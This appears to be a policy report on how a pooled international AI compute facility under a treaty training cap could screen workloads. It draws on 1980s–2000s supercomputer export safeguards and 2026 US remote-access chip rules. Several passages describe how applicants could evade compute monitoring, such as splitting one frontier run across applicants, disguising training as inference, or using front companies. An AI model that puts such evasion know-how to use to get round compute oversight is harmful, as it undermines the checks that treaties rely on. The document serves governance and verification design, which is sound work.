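# Screening permitted workloads in a shared international AI compute facility

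## What a pooled facility is and what it has to tell apart

A pooled AI compute facility is a data centre whose chips several states pay for and share. "Compute" means computing power, and the chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that do the arithmetic behind modern AI. Someone has to decide whose programs run on any shared machine, usually because there isn't enough machine time for everyone. That decision becomes a security matter when the same states have also agreed to cap AI training. Staff must then allow science and everyday AI use but refuse training runs that the cap forbids and any work that would help someone build a weapon.

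No such facility exists, as far as anyone has reported. Some countries already share machines without a cap, but the cap itself exists only in draft treaties. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools publicly owned supercomputers across European states and has offered them for AI training since 2024, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nigeria wants to link its AI chips with those of Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya to build language models that none of the four could run alone, according to Camara in *Infrastructures IA*.

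### Training, fine-tuning and inference

An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. In training, chips find these weights by running an example through the model, measuring how far the output missed, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Engineers measure the amount of computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven, while FLOP per second is a speed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at about 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 (2023) at about 2 x 10^25. Frontier-scale training uses about as much computation as it took to train the most capable current models, or more.

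Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, such as court judgments or conversations in Swahili. Inference means running a model to get outputs, without changing its weights.

### Why states might pool their chips

One reason to share a facility is money. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled the trade in AI computing across 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware makes up most of the bill and sells at a world price. Cheap electricity therefore does little for a country that cannot afford the chips, and many governments cannot borrow much more to buy them. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, compare a shared pool to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states built together because the machines cost too much for each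 alone. They name two motives besides economic growth. Countries without an AI industry want a say in the technology, and leading states can offer access to it to persuade others to accept common safety rules. They also warn that sharing resources could spread technology with military uses and make recipients dependent on whoever supplies it.

A global cap on training adds a different kind of reason to pool chips, because chips in one place are easier to monitor. The most detailed example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI, built with anything like present methods, would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with commentary. The United States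 and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. The treaty would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP, restrict some AI research, and prohibit anyone from holding large groups of chips without supervision.

The proposal would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a facility that the owner's government has declared and inspectors monitor. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100 chip, 989 trillion operations per second at a standard precision. Chips would count together if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job, so an owner could not avoid the limit by spreading them over several rooms. Memory would also be limited, to 1,280 gigabytes. States would have 120 days to find and move everything above the limit. Sixteen H100s cost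 about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues chose the number partly because very few individuals own that many. They also estimate that 16 chips, used very efficiently, would need about two years to complete a training run of the size they want to forbid.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements. Only the one by Scher and colleagues gathers chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten still build on that proposal because, if every other check fails, the operator of a single site can cut the power to all its chips at once.

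The draft treaty would not create a pool. Large data centres would stay where they are, under private ownership, with inspectors inside. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger data centre and use them remotely, and the coalition's technical body could order a state to consolidate further if it had too many sites to monitor. For a country with a few hundred chips scattered over its universities, a site shared with its neighbours seems the natural result, though this is an inference and no clause requires it. Scher and colleagues list access to AI infrastructure among the benefits that might persuade states to join, but they concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

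### One imaginary facility

Suppose, then, that several states build one. It holds 10,000 H100-class chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (the 989 trillion, rounded up). Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 percent of that speed in practice:

10,000 x 10^15 x 0.4 = 4 x 10^18 FLOP per second.

That comes to about 3.5 x 10^23 FLOP a day and 10^25 a month. The whole facility could repeat GPT-2's training in about four minutes and GPT-4's in 58 days. It is small by industry standards. It would draw about 10 megawatts and hold roughly one in 2,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten give as the world total. It is still 625 times as large as anything the 16-chip rule leaves unsupervised.

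The facility stands in a host state that makes no advanced chips. This choice of host is plausible because, in Lokshin's model, a country's ability to sell computing abroad depends mostly on whether buyers trust its contracts, regulation and politics. The facility's hardware falls under the export law of another country, the supplier state, which can attach conditions or stop deliveries. The members include the United States, China and several middle-income countries. An on-site screening office vets applicants and admits, refuses or stops their workloads. A workload, or job, is any program that an applicant runs on the chips. A review board of specialists judges the projects that the office cannot settle by rule.

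These people hold so much power because the applicants they refuse have few alternatives. Today, if one cloud company turns a researcher away, the researcher can try another. Under the 16-chip rule, an applicant the office refuses can fall back only on 16 chips. A job that would fill the facility for one day would take 625 days on those chips, even if it ran just as efficiently. Other monitored data centres might take the work, but a researcher in a middle-income country may have no claim on any of them, so for many applicants a refusal would end the project.

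### Four kinds of request

The office has to distinguish four kinds of request: ordinary science, fine-tuning, inference, and frontier-scale or weapons-relevant training. The members built the facility for the first three. Applicants are unlikely to declare weapons-relevant training, so the office has to check for it in requests labelled as something else.

A group of hospitals might ask to train a model on the proteins of respiratory viruses to predict which mutations will let a virus evade the antibodies people already carry. Vaccine designers need those predictions, but they would also help someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous. The application is honest and correctly labelled "medical research", yet the model is still hazardous. A rule that sorts applications by field makes this hazard harder to catch. The draft treaty, for instance, lets the coalition exempt medical technology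 from its limits on training. That is reasonable in a text aimed at superintelligence, but an office that also has to consider pathogens could not approve a project just because it is medical.

Fine-tuning covers an even wider range. An agriculture ministry might want to adapt an openly released model to advise farmers in a local language. If the job takes 100 chips for a day, it uses about 3.5 x 10^21 FLOP. Another applicant might file the same form for the same starting model but ask for the whole facility for a month. That is 3,000 times as much computation, and more than twice the roughly 4 x 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of early 2025. Both jobs are fine-tuning in the sense that they continue training an existing model. Scher and colleagues therefore count fine-tuning as training and set a separate, lower limit for further work on models that predate the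 treaty. The weights of many such models are already public and cannot be recalled, but a treaty can still prevent large-scale further training of them.

A workload's size is not enough to tell whether it should be permitted, because even a very small fine-tuning job can remove a model's safeguards. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors might prove beyond doubt that a run stayed under some number of operations and still not know whether that number was relevant to the danger.

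Inference can help advance AI even though it doesn't produce a new model. A software company might ask for 2,000 chips to run an existing model as a coding assistant. Once admitted, it could set thousands of copies to work on better methods of training AI, or have them write millions of worked solutions that somebody elsewhere will use to train the next model. The weights would never change, and the company's application would still be accurate. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that nobody is putting an old one to dangerous use. They thought this was tolerable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up progress toward superintelligence. An office that opened now could not rely on that judgement, because it was about the models of that time.

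Finally, applicants can split a frontier-scale training run across several smaller requests. Suppose four universities each ask for 2,500 chips for 58 days. Each project is a quarter of the size of GPT-4's training, so if the four are secretly one project, together they match it. Engineers can spread a single run over separate groups of chips, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a run that none could manage alone. The office therefore has to ask who is behind each application as well as how big it is. It could just as easily make the opposite mistake and reject a run only because it is large. A very large run may be training a model that only steers cars, and the draft treaty leaves room to exempt such work even above its ceiling.

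A label applied in good faith can also mislead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers the case in which regulators correctly observe how much compute goes to safety research, but the research still makes the models more capable.

### Two kinds of error

The office can wrongly admit a dangerous job or wrongly refuse a harmless one. Scher and colleagues would rather err towards refusal, because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model and a mistake might be irreversible. That argument is hard to rebut for the largest runs, but it is much weaker for most jobs in the queue, where a wrong admission could do only limited harm and a wrong refusal would hurt a hospital or a weather service.

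Turning away harmless work can also reduce safety, because states that joined the agreement partly for access to chips would have a reason to leave, and chips outside the agreement have no inspectors. Broad rules quickly shut out harmless users. Baker and colleagues note that American controls on chip exports to whole countries affect benign users as well as the military users they target. Slow screening can also drive states away. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) identifies manual peer review, rather than a shortage of hardware, as the limit on growth at shared research computing facilities. Those reviewers judge only scientific merit and the need for computing time. A screening office would also have to consider identity, danger and law.

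The steps below are listed in the order an application would go through them. From the third step onward, staff may need to see code, data or weights that the applicant has good reason to keep secret, so each of those steps also depends on how well the facility can protect that material.

| Step | A dangerous job gets in when... | A harmless job stays out when... |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn what the host state and supplier state allow | a barred company applies through a subsidiary that no list names | a ban on a whole country shuts out its hospitals |
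| 2. Vet the applicant, its owners and its funders | a front company presents genuine papers | a new research group has no record to show |
| 3. Compare the size of the run with the ceiling | several applicants split one run between them | a large weather model exceeds a limit meant for general-purpose AI |
| 4. Send doubtful projects to the review board | the board looks at the stated purpose and overlooks what else the model can do | the board turns down everything that involves a virus |
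| 5. Check the job while it runs | training passes for inference until it has finished | an unusual but honest program sets off an alarm and the office stops it |
| 6. Give reasons for a refusal and hear the appeal | a powerful member presses the office to reverse a sound decision | the office keeps its reasons secret, so the applicant cannot correct a mistake |

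## How exported supercomputers were policed from the 1980s to the 2000s

The closest precedent for a screening office is the set of conditions the United States attached to supercomputers sold abroad. In the 1980s, supercomputers were useful to both weather forecasters and bomb designers, and only American and Japanese companies made them. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). When American officials licensed a sale to a country they distrusted, they made the buyer promise in writing to use the machine only for approved work.

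### What the buyer signed

The promise took the form of a Security Safeguard Plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, gives the standard text as it stood after April 2006 in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The bureau used this text for about 90 percent of its licences to "Tier 3" countries, a group that included China, India, Israel and Russia, according to its *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

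The buyer first certified that the computer would do only what the bureau had approved. A list of forbidden work followed:

- nuclear explosives and their components
- rockets and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- factories for chemical or biological weapons
- nuclear fuel plants in countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- any national security work that the exporting country's government had not authorised

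The buyer also could not resell the computer, move it elsewhere in the country or make it faster without the bureau's permission.

Most of the daily policing fell to security staff at the site. They had to guard the computer around the clock, approve every user, and change passwords often and at unpredictable times. They also had to inspect programs "as necessary", remove any that did not fit the licence, and keep usage logs for at least two years so that American officials could read them. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not touch or program the machine without US permission, although commercial buyers only had to stop them from programming it. Remote use also needed the bureau's permission. The buyer agreed to inspections at short notice, in which officials could analyse any program that had run, compare the logs with the licence and check who the users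 were.

Several clauses depend on the term "computational access", which means the ability to create, load or execute a program. System administrators have this access, but people who only retrieve stored data or enter transactions into an approved program, as a bank clerk does, do not. The distinction was sensible because a bank's program does much the same thing whoever enters the transactions.

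Under the plan's definition, an applicant who fine-tunes a model in an AI facility would have computational access, since fine-tuning means loading and running a training program. An applicant who only sends questions to a hosted model, whose weights stay in the facility, would not have it. But some hosted models write and run code on request, so their users could get new programs made and executed without having computational access.

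Officials could also impose stricter conditions. The Commerce Department's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, published in the Federal Register in January 1996, listed 36 safeguards from which they could choose for each sale. One of them divided all work into two modes. In development mode, users could write and change programs but had limited computing resources. In production mode, they had the full machine but could not alter anything, because the security staff and the manufacturer's representatives had already certified and locked the program. The operating system recorded how each certified program behaved so that staff could build a statistical profile of it.

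A university under these conditions had to set up a review group with experts from each department that would use the machine. The group judged every request, estimated how much computing each project should need, and reported monthly on runs that exceeded the estimate. Staff could suspend a run and inspect its output. An independent consultant, acceptable to both governments but paid by the buyer, audited the site every quarter.

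A screening office could borrow much of this almost unchanged. The standard plan is a weaker precedent because it left out the manufacturer's representatives who would have worked alongside the buyer's staff, leaving the buyer to police itself between inspections.

### Two Crays for India

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American negotiators at first demanded that Americans operate it and be allowed to inspect it without notice, and India rejected both demands as infringements of its sovereignty. After a year of deadlock, the two sides reached a tentative agreement in December 1986 on the machine, then priced at $15 million. Washington had reportedly dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

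The final agreements followed in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, at $20 million. According to the national weather centre, NCMRWF, the machine was dedicated on 25 March 1989. Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* says it remained under direct American security until 1994, so Americans guarded it regardless of what their negotiators had conceded.

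The guards did turn people away. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that Indian newspapers complained of "American highhandedness" in May 1992, after aeronautical engineers failed to get time on the weather computer for urgent calculations on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited the episode as proof that safeguards worked. The episode is good evidence that the safeguards stopped people who stated their purpose openly, but it cannot show whether anyone got in by describing a missile calculation as something else.

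Cray built a second supercomputer, priced at $10 million, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Officials in Washington argued for two years about how to prevent its use in nuclear weapons and missile work, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. Nobody else wanted to buy the machine, whose technology was 11 years old, and by March 1993 staff at Cray's Wisconsin factory were using it to test spare parts.

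India had meanwhile set aside $10 million to develop its own supercomputer. Within three years its engineers had built PARAM by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. According to Auerbach, the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy, and a PARAM cost $350,000. The 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes.

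Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray in Washington, said the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin thought the same events showed the policy was right. He directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that opposed the sale, and argued that a country's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell it an assault rifle.

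Cray's account looks weaker given later evidence. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in Tier 3 countries, according to the companion *Export Controls* report (1998) from GAO, Congress's auditor. Martin and Raghuram counted 30 PARAM sales by 1996, only four of them abroad. Buyers had to adapt their programs to the machine. An engineer who had moved from PARAM's developer to Cray's side said PARAM gave inexact results on the weather centre's forecasting program, though PARAM's director disputed this. India's atomic research centre was planning to buy a Cray even though it had built its own supercomputer. The weather centre bought new Crays in 2001 and 2006.

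The problem with Milhollin's reading is that the delay was short. The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998) reported that IBM installed a supercomputer at the same institute in Bangalore in 1994, with a licence from the Commerce Department. The refusal therefore kept one American machine out of the institute for a few years. It also encouraged India to build computers that it could use for nuclear work with no foreign guard in the room.

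### A shared machine in Israel

The sale that most resembles a pooled facility was to Israel. In November 1994 the United States approved a Cray supercomputer for a network connecting the country's leading universities. One of these was the Technion, which, according to a Pentagon-sponsored study, had helped design a nuclear missile's re-entry vehicle. In 1989 Washington had refused Cray a licence to sell directly to the Technion, but the shared machine gave the university's researchers access to a Cray.

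According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, five US agencies argued for months over the sale to Israel. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the arms control agency voted against it, while the Commerce and State Departments voted for it. The Energy Department later dropped its objection to the shared Cray but opposed several smaller computers meant for individual universities. Its officials reasoned that a scientist who wanted to work on a bomb would be less likely to be caught using a small machine in his own building. The National Security Council finally approved the sale.

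The Energy Department's reasoning supports pooling, but the opponents also had a strong case. One official said "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". If Israel used the machine to design aircraft, experts would find it nearly impossible to tell the airflow calculations from those for a missile. Milhollin had made the same objection in The Washington Post (1990), adding that a university free to study nuclear fusion would run the computations that a hydrogen bomb designer needs. Cray's staff would always have access to the machine, but would not watch it constantly and could not disable it if someone misused it.

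### Sales to weapons laboratories

Some of the worst failures of the 1990s involved sales that had no safeguard plan because the sellers had not applied for a licence. The January 1996 rules allowed companies to sell mid-range supercomputers to civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries without a licence, but the company had to determine that the buyer was civilian.

In September 1996 Silicon Graphics shipped four computers, worth $650,000, to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories. The buyer had said it would use them to model water pollution from radioactive substances. Before shipping, Silicon Graphics checked that the laboratory was not on the US list of banned customers. A $7 million IBM system reached another weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, reportedly through a European middleman. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997)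 reports that the Commerce Department had turned down Russian attempts to buy similar machines openly. The purchases became public when Russia's atomic energy minister announced them at a press conference.

An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million, slightly more than the system's price. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a civilian computing centre in the same town.

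The original sale of the computer to the institute in Bangalore was legal, but IBM upgraded it twice in 1997 without a licence. The upgrades raised its speed from 1.4 billion operations per second to 3.2 billion and then 5.8 billion, when the licensing threshold was 2 billion. IBM said it had no indication that the institute had used the machine for anything but university research. In China, a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence, and it was later found at a military research institute in Changsha. It was returned to the United States in November 1997.

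### The audit of 1998

Congress asked its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the system. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Commerce Department had approved 395 supercomputer licences in fiscal 1995 but only 42 in fiscal 1997, while the number of machines exported rose steeply. Almost 96 percent of exports in the previous two years had needed no licence. Companies now did much of the screening, but they often lacked the information to tell a Chinese civilian buyer from a military one. Some didn't know who their final customers were, and one had listed the end use of several computers as "resale".

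Where the government did require safeguards, it made little effort to check them. Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded these checks as the exporter's job.

Officials visited some buyers after delivery, but they confirmed only that the computer was where it should be. They had no special training in computers, and Energy Department scientists said a user could easily conceal what a machine was doing. Finding out would have required experts to examine the machine's internal data, which GAO called costly and intrusive. China allowed no visits before June 1998. Britain, France and Germany insisted on doing the checks themselves and sending Washington the results.

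By then, Congress had ordered a visit for every computer above a set speed in Tier 3 countries. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that officials had checked 104 of the 390 machines exported in fiscal 1998 and judged all 104 satisfactory. Because the visits could establish so little about how the computers were used, these results are weak evidence that nobody was misusing them.

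### A threshold that kept rising

The US used a computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide whether exporting it required a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace most of the changes to the speed limits, and GAO gives the figure for a 1998 PC. From 1996, the table shows the limits for Tier 3 countries.

| Year | Speed above which a sale needed a licence (MTOPS) | Ordinary hardware at about that time |
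|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilians | a 1998 office PC: about 408 |
| 1999 | raised to 6,500 and 12,300 | |
| 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | |
| 2001 | 85,000 | |
| 2002 | 190,000 | one Itanium chip: 6,500; a server with 32 of them: 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits exporting an ordinary PC to a Chinese military buyer would have required a licence. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure ranked modern machines badly and that buyers could assemble ever larger clusters from ordinary parts.

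Officials raised the limit mainly because faster computers had become common, and they had little evidence about which speeds were dangerous. They could not explain to GAO why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in 1996, and the Energy Department did not finish its study of how foreign nuclear programmes might use such machines until two and a half years later. In a 1999 fact sheet, the White House acknowledged that no definite line separated military from civilian levels of computing power. It justified the new limits by calling computers below them "uncontrollable", but GAO found in 2000 that nobody had clearly defined the term.

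### From one supplier to many members

A pooled facility would avoid some of these problems because its staff would run the machine. American officials had to travel to Russia or China just to confirm where a computer was. A screening office would already know where the machine was, would hold the logs and could stop a job within minutes, and customers could not add processors without the staff noticing.

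It would still be hard to judge what a program is for, whether it models a virus or calculates airflow. The American rules gave officials the right to investigate such cases, but they later stopped using it. A screening office could lapse in the same way unless someone outside it regularly checks that its staff still read the logs and inspect programs.

Refusals would also be harder to get around. When India was refused a Cray, it wired together ordinary computers to build PARAM. The draft treaty's 16-chip limit would prevent this, so a university that the office turned away could not build its own supercomputer. A government still might, but it would have to break the agreement or leave it.

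The largest difference is that the United States set the terms for India, which had no right to inspect American computers in return, whereas a pool would put American and Chinese applicants through the same checks as everyone else. This should make the checks easier to accept for a country that objects, as India did, to foreign supervision. But the United States could punish a cheating buyer by withholding spare parts and future licences, whereas the members of a pool would have to discipline a partner that helps pay for the facility and votes on its rules. Even within the US government, five agencies needed months and a ruling from the National Security Council to settle the Israeli sale, and a pool of sovereign states would have no higher body to settle its members' disputes.

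Members also couldn't copy the nationality bans, since they could hardly exclude one another's citizens, though the supplier state might still insist on its own bans. As of August 2026, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* of the US Export Administration Regulations still requires a signed safeguard plan for high-performance computers going to Tier 3 countries, alongside newer requirements for AI chips.

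## What the host state and the chip supplier will allow

The host state and the chip supplier's state can both overrule the screening office, even before it reads an application. The host state decides who may enter the country and whose money its banks may accept. The supplier state, which is the United States for Nvidia's chips, continues to apply its export law to the chips after they go abroad. Since 19 November 2026, American law has required a licence if Chinese companies use more than a certain amount of a foreign data centre. In the imaginary facility, the limit is about 760 of the 10,000 chips.

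### How American law follows a chip

American export law covers shipments out of the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which a chip stays in the same foreign country but gets a new user or a new use. If the facility lent 500 H100s to a university in the next town, it would have to check American law first, even if no American took part.

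Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law can apply to goods that have never been in the United States if a foreign factory made them using certain American technology, software or equipment. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives an example. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to deal with. Chip factories then needed a licence from Washington to deliver chips to those developers.

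US export rules usually don't apply to foreign-made products with only a little American content. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the November rule removes that exemption for equipment bound for the data centres it covers. The facility therefore could not avoid the rules by buying servers from a European or Asian assembler.

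Until November, the law controlled the sale of chips but not their rental. BIS had concluded in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in a third country.

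Buying was harder because, since November 2023, companies based in China have needed a licence for advanced AI chips wherever they want to install them. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement also applies to their foreign subsidiaries.

The difference between buying and renting chips affects how the members should pay for the facility. If a Chinese company contributed its own chips, it would need a licence for even the first one. If the facility owns all the chips and the company only uses them, the company should come under the November rule, which requires a licence only above a threshold. BIS might still object that China partly owns the facility and votes on its decisions.

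American policy had already changed direction twice in the two years before the November rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and controlled the weights of some AI models. It measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an exception for purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Larger purchases under an ordinary licence would have counted against a quota for the host country, according to BIS's *Advanced compute resources*. A country hosting a pooled facility would therefore have used its own quota for chips that its neighbours shared.

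BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. A group of states that began planning a facility in January 2025 would have faced a quota, then 18 months of uncertainty, and then a test based on where customers are headquartered.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who supplies advanced AI chips knowing that they will go into a certain kind of data centre. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. What matters is whether it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in group D:5. D:5 is the American list of countries under an arms embargo, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on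 sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 of them, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. (BIS writes "Super Intelligence" throughout where it used to write "AI", because an executive order changed the official term. The rule covers ordinary AI chips.)

A supplier could hardly claim ignorance when China is a founding member of the facility. Data centres must also investigate whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, so a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

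Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one system among several buildings. It applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites that share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. If the facility joined two others of the same size in such a network, the network would hold 30,000 chips, but Chinese companies could still have only about 760 of them before someone needed a licence.

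A licence can also become necessary long after the chips are delivered. Suppose the facility opened without Chinese users and admitted China two years later. Once Chinese companies passed the threshold, the facility's owner or operator would need a licence, even if it had bought the chips second-hand.

Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The 90-day period would not help a facility that has yet to open. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so the position of existing data centres is not entirely clear.

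Commercial recommender systems are exempt because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could therefore use 5,000 chips to recommend shoes without a licence, but a Chinese drug company would need one to design medicines with the same number of chips. Anyone negotiating for a pool can cite the exemption as a case in which BIS agreed to judge a workload by its function as well as its customer.

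A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whoever will use them. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An international facility in one of these five countries would not be exempt, so it would need a licence even if China were not a member.

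Choosing another host gives only limited protection, because the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. The Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, so the office's mistakes could hurt the host too. A host such as India would still have to sign a Security Safeguard Plan.

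The rule took effect before the public could comment on it, as US procedure allows for an "interim final" rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or the definitions.

### What 12 million TPP buys

An H100 carries out 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989 x 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,824 = 758 chips.

The facility has about 158 million TPP, so the threshold is 7.6 percent of the total, or 760 chips. If ten members had equal shares, each would get 1,000 chips, and Chinese companies could not use all of China's share without a licence. If China paid for a quarter of the facility, it would expect 2,500 chips, more than three times the number allowed without a licence. Other members might also be on the embargo list. BIS writes of "companies" in the plural, so the office should assume that customers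 from all the listed countries share the 760-chip limit.

At the 40 percent efficiency assumed for the facility, 760 chips running all year would still perform about 9.6 x 10^24 FLOP. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months, if the facility's own run ceiling allowed it.

However, TPP measures only speed, regardless of how long the chips run. Read literally, the rule would require a licence for a Chinese company that used 5,000 chips for one hour, although that job is only 7.2 x 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what 760 chips could do in a year. The facility would want to limit total computation for its own purposes, but to stay within American law it also has to limit how many chips Chinese companies use at once. The office therefore needs a running count of chips in use, grouped by the location of each customer's ultimate headquarters.

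Faster chips would reduce the free share further. If the facility replaced its H100s with chips twice as fast, about 380 of them would reach the threshold of 12 million TPP. A fixed threshold will probably go out of date, as the supercomputer limits of the 1990s did.

### Is a university a company?

Much of the Chinese demand for a pooled facility would come from universities, hospitals and state institutes. Whether they count towards the 760 chips depends on whether the restriction covers only companies, and BIS's wording is inconsistent. In the summary of its rule, BIS restricts computing power for "companies" in the listed countries, but a few pages later it describes the same restriction using "an entity headquartered in" one of them. Law firms also differ, with Morrison Foerster using "companies" and the Wiley alert using "an entity".

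BIS's explanation does not settle whether the rule applies only to "companies" or to any "entity". If it applies only to companies in the ordinary sense, a Chinese public university could use half the facility without an American licence. "Entity" would certainly include the university and probably a ministry too.

The rule's purpose favours the broader reading. BIS wants to prevent the training and use of models that support military and intelligence work, and a state laboratory is at least as likely as a retailer to do such work. But BIS could easily have written "entities" everywhere, as it has in other chip rules, and a government that faces penalties would normally assume that BIS chose the narrower word deliberately.

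The office should treat every Chinese organisation as covered until BIS answers. The member states could ask for a definition before the comment period closes, but they might not like the reply, and the current ambiguity leaves them room to argue. Even a narrow definition would not allow a company to work through a friendly university, because the rule covers indirect access and computing done "for" a company as well as by one.

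### What the host can block

Sanctions can stop an approved project even when nobody objects to the research. If the host state has frozen the assets of an applicant's parent organisation, a local bank may refuse the applicant's payments, and staff who run its job may be committing an offence. Iran and Israel are both members of SESAME, a particle accelerator in Jordan. The other members had accepted Iran, but it had trouble paying its dues because sanctions cut its banks off from the international banking system.

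Visa law matters more for the facility's own institutions than for ordinary applicants, who can work remotely. A host state that refuses entry to a Chinese engineer or an American inspector can decide who works in the screening office. It can also change the review board's vote by keeping out one specialist.

Hosting the facility in the European Union would add further limits. The EU is extending the rules of EuroHPC, its shared supercomputing body, to "AI gigafactories", which it plans to equip with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By default, those rules give the EU's share of computing time to users in its member states and in countries associated with its research programmes. They also allow EuroHPC to exclude suppliers on security grounds. If the pool used EU money or shared a gigafactory's site, its members would have to negotiate exceptions for their own researchers, and perhaps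 for any Chinese hardware.

### Ways to bind the host and the supplier

An international organisation usually protects itself from interference by a host state through a headquarters agreement, in which the state promises it certain freedoms on its territory. The host government would have to promise entry to staff and inspectors, protect the facility's bank accounts and accept that its police could not search the building at will. Its parliament would probably have to change some laws. In return, the host would get jobs, prestige and perhaps extra computing time.

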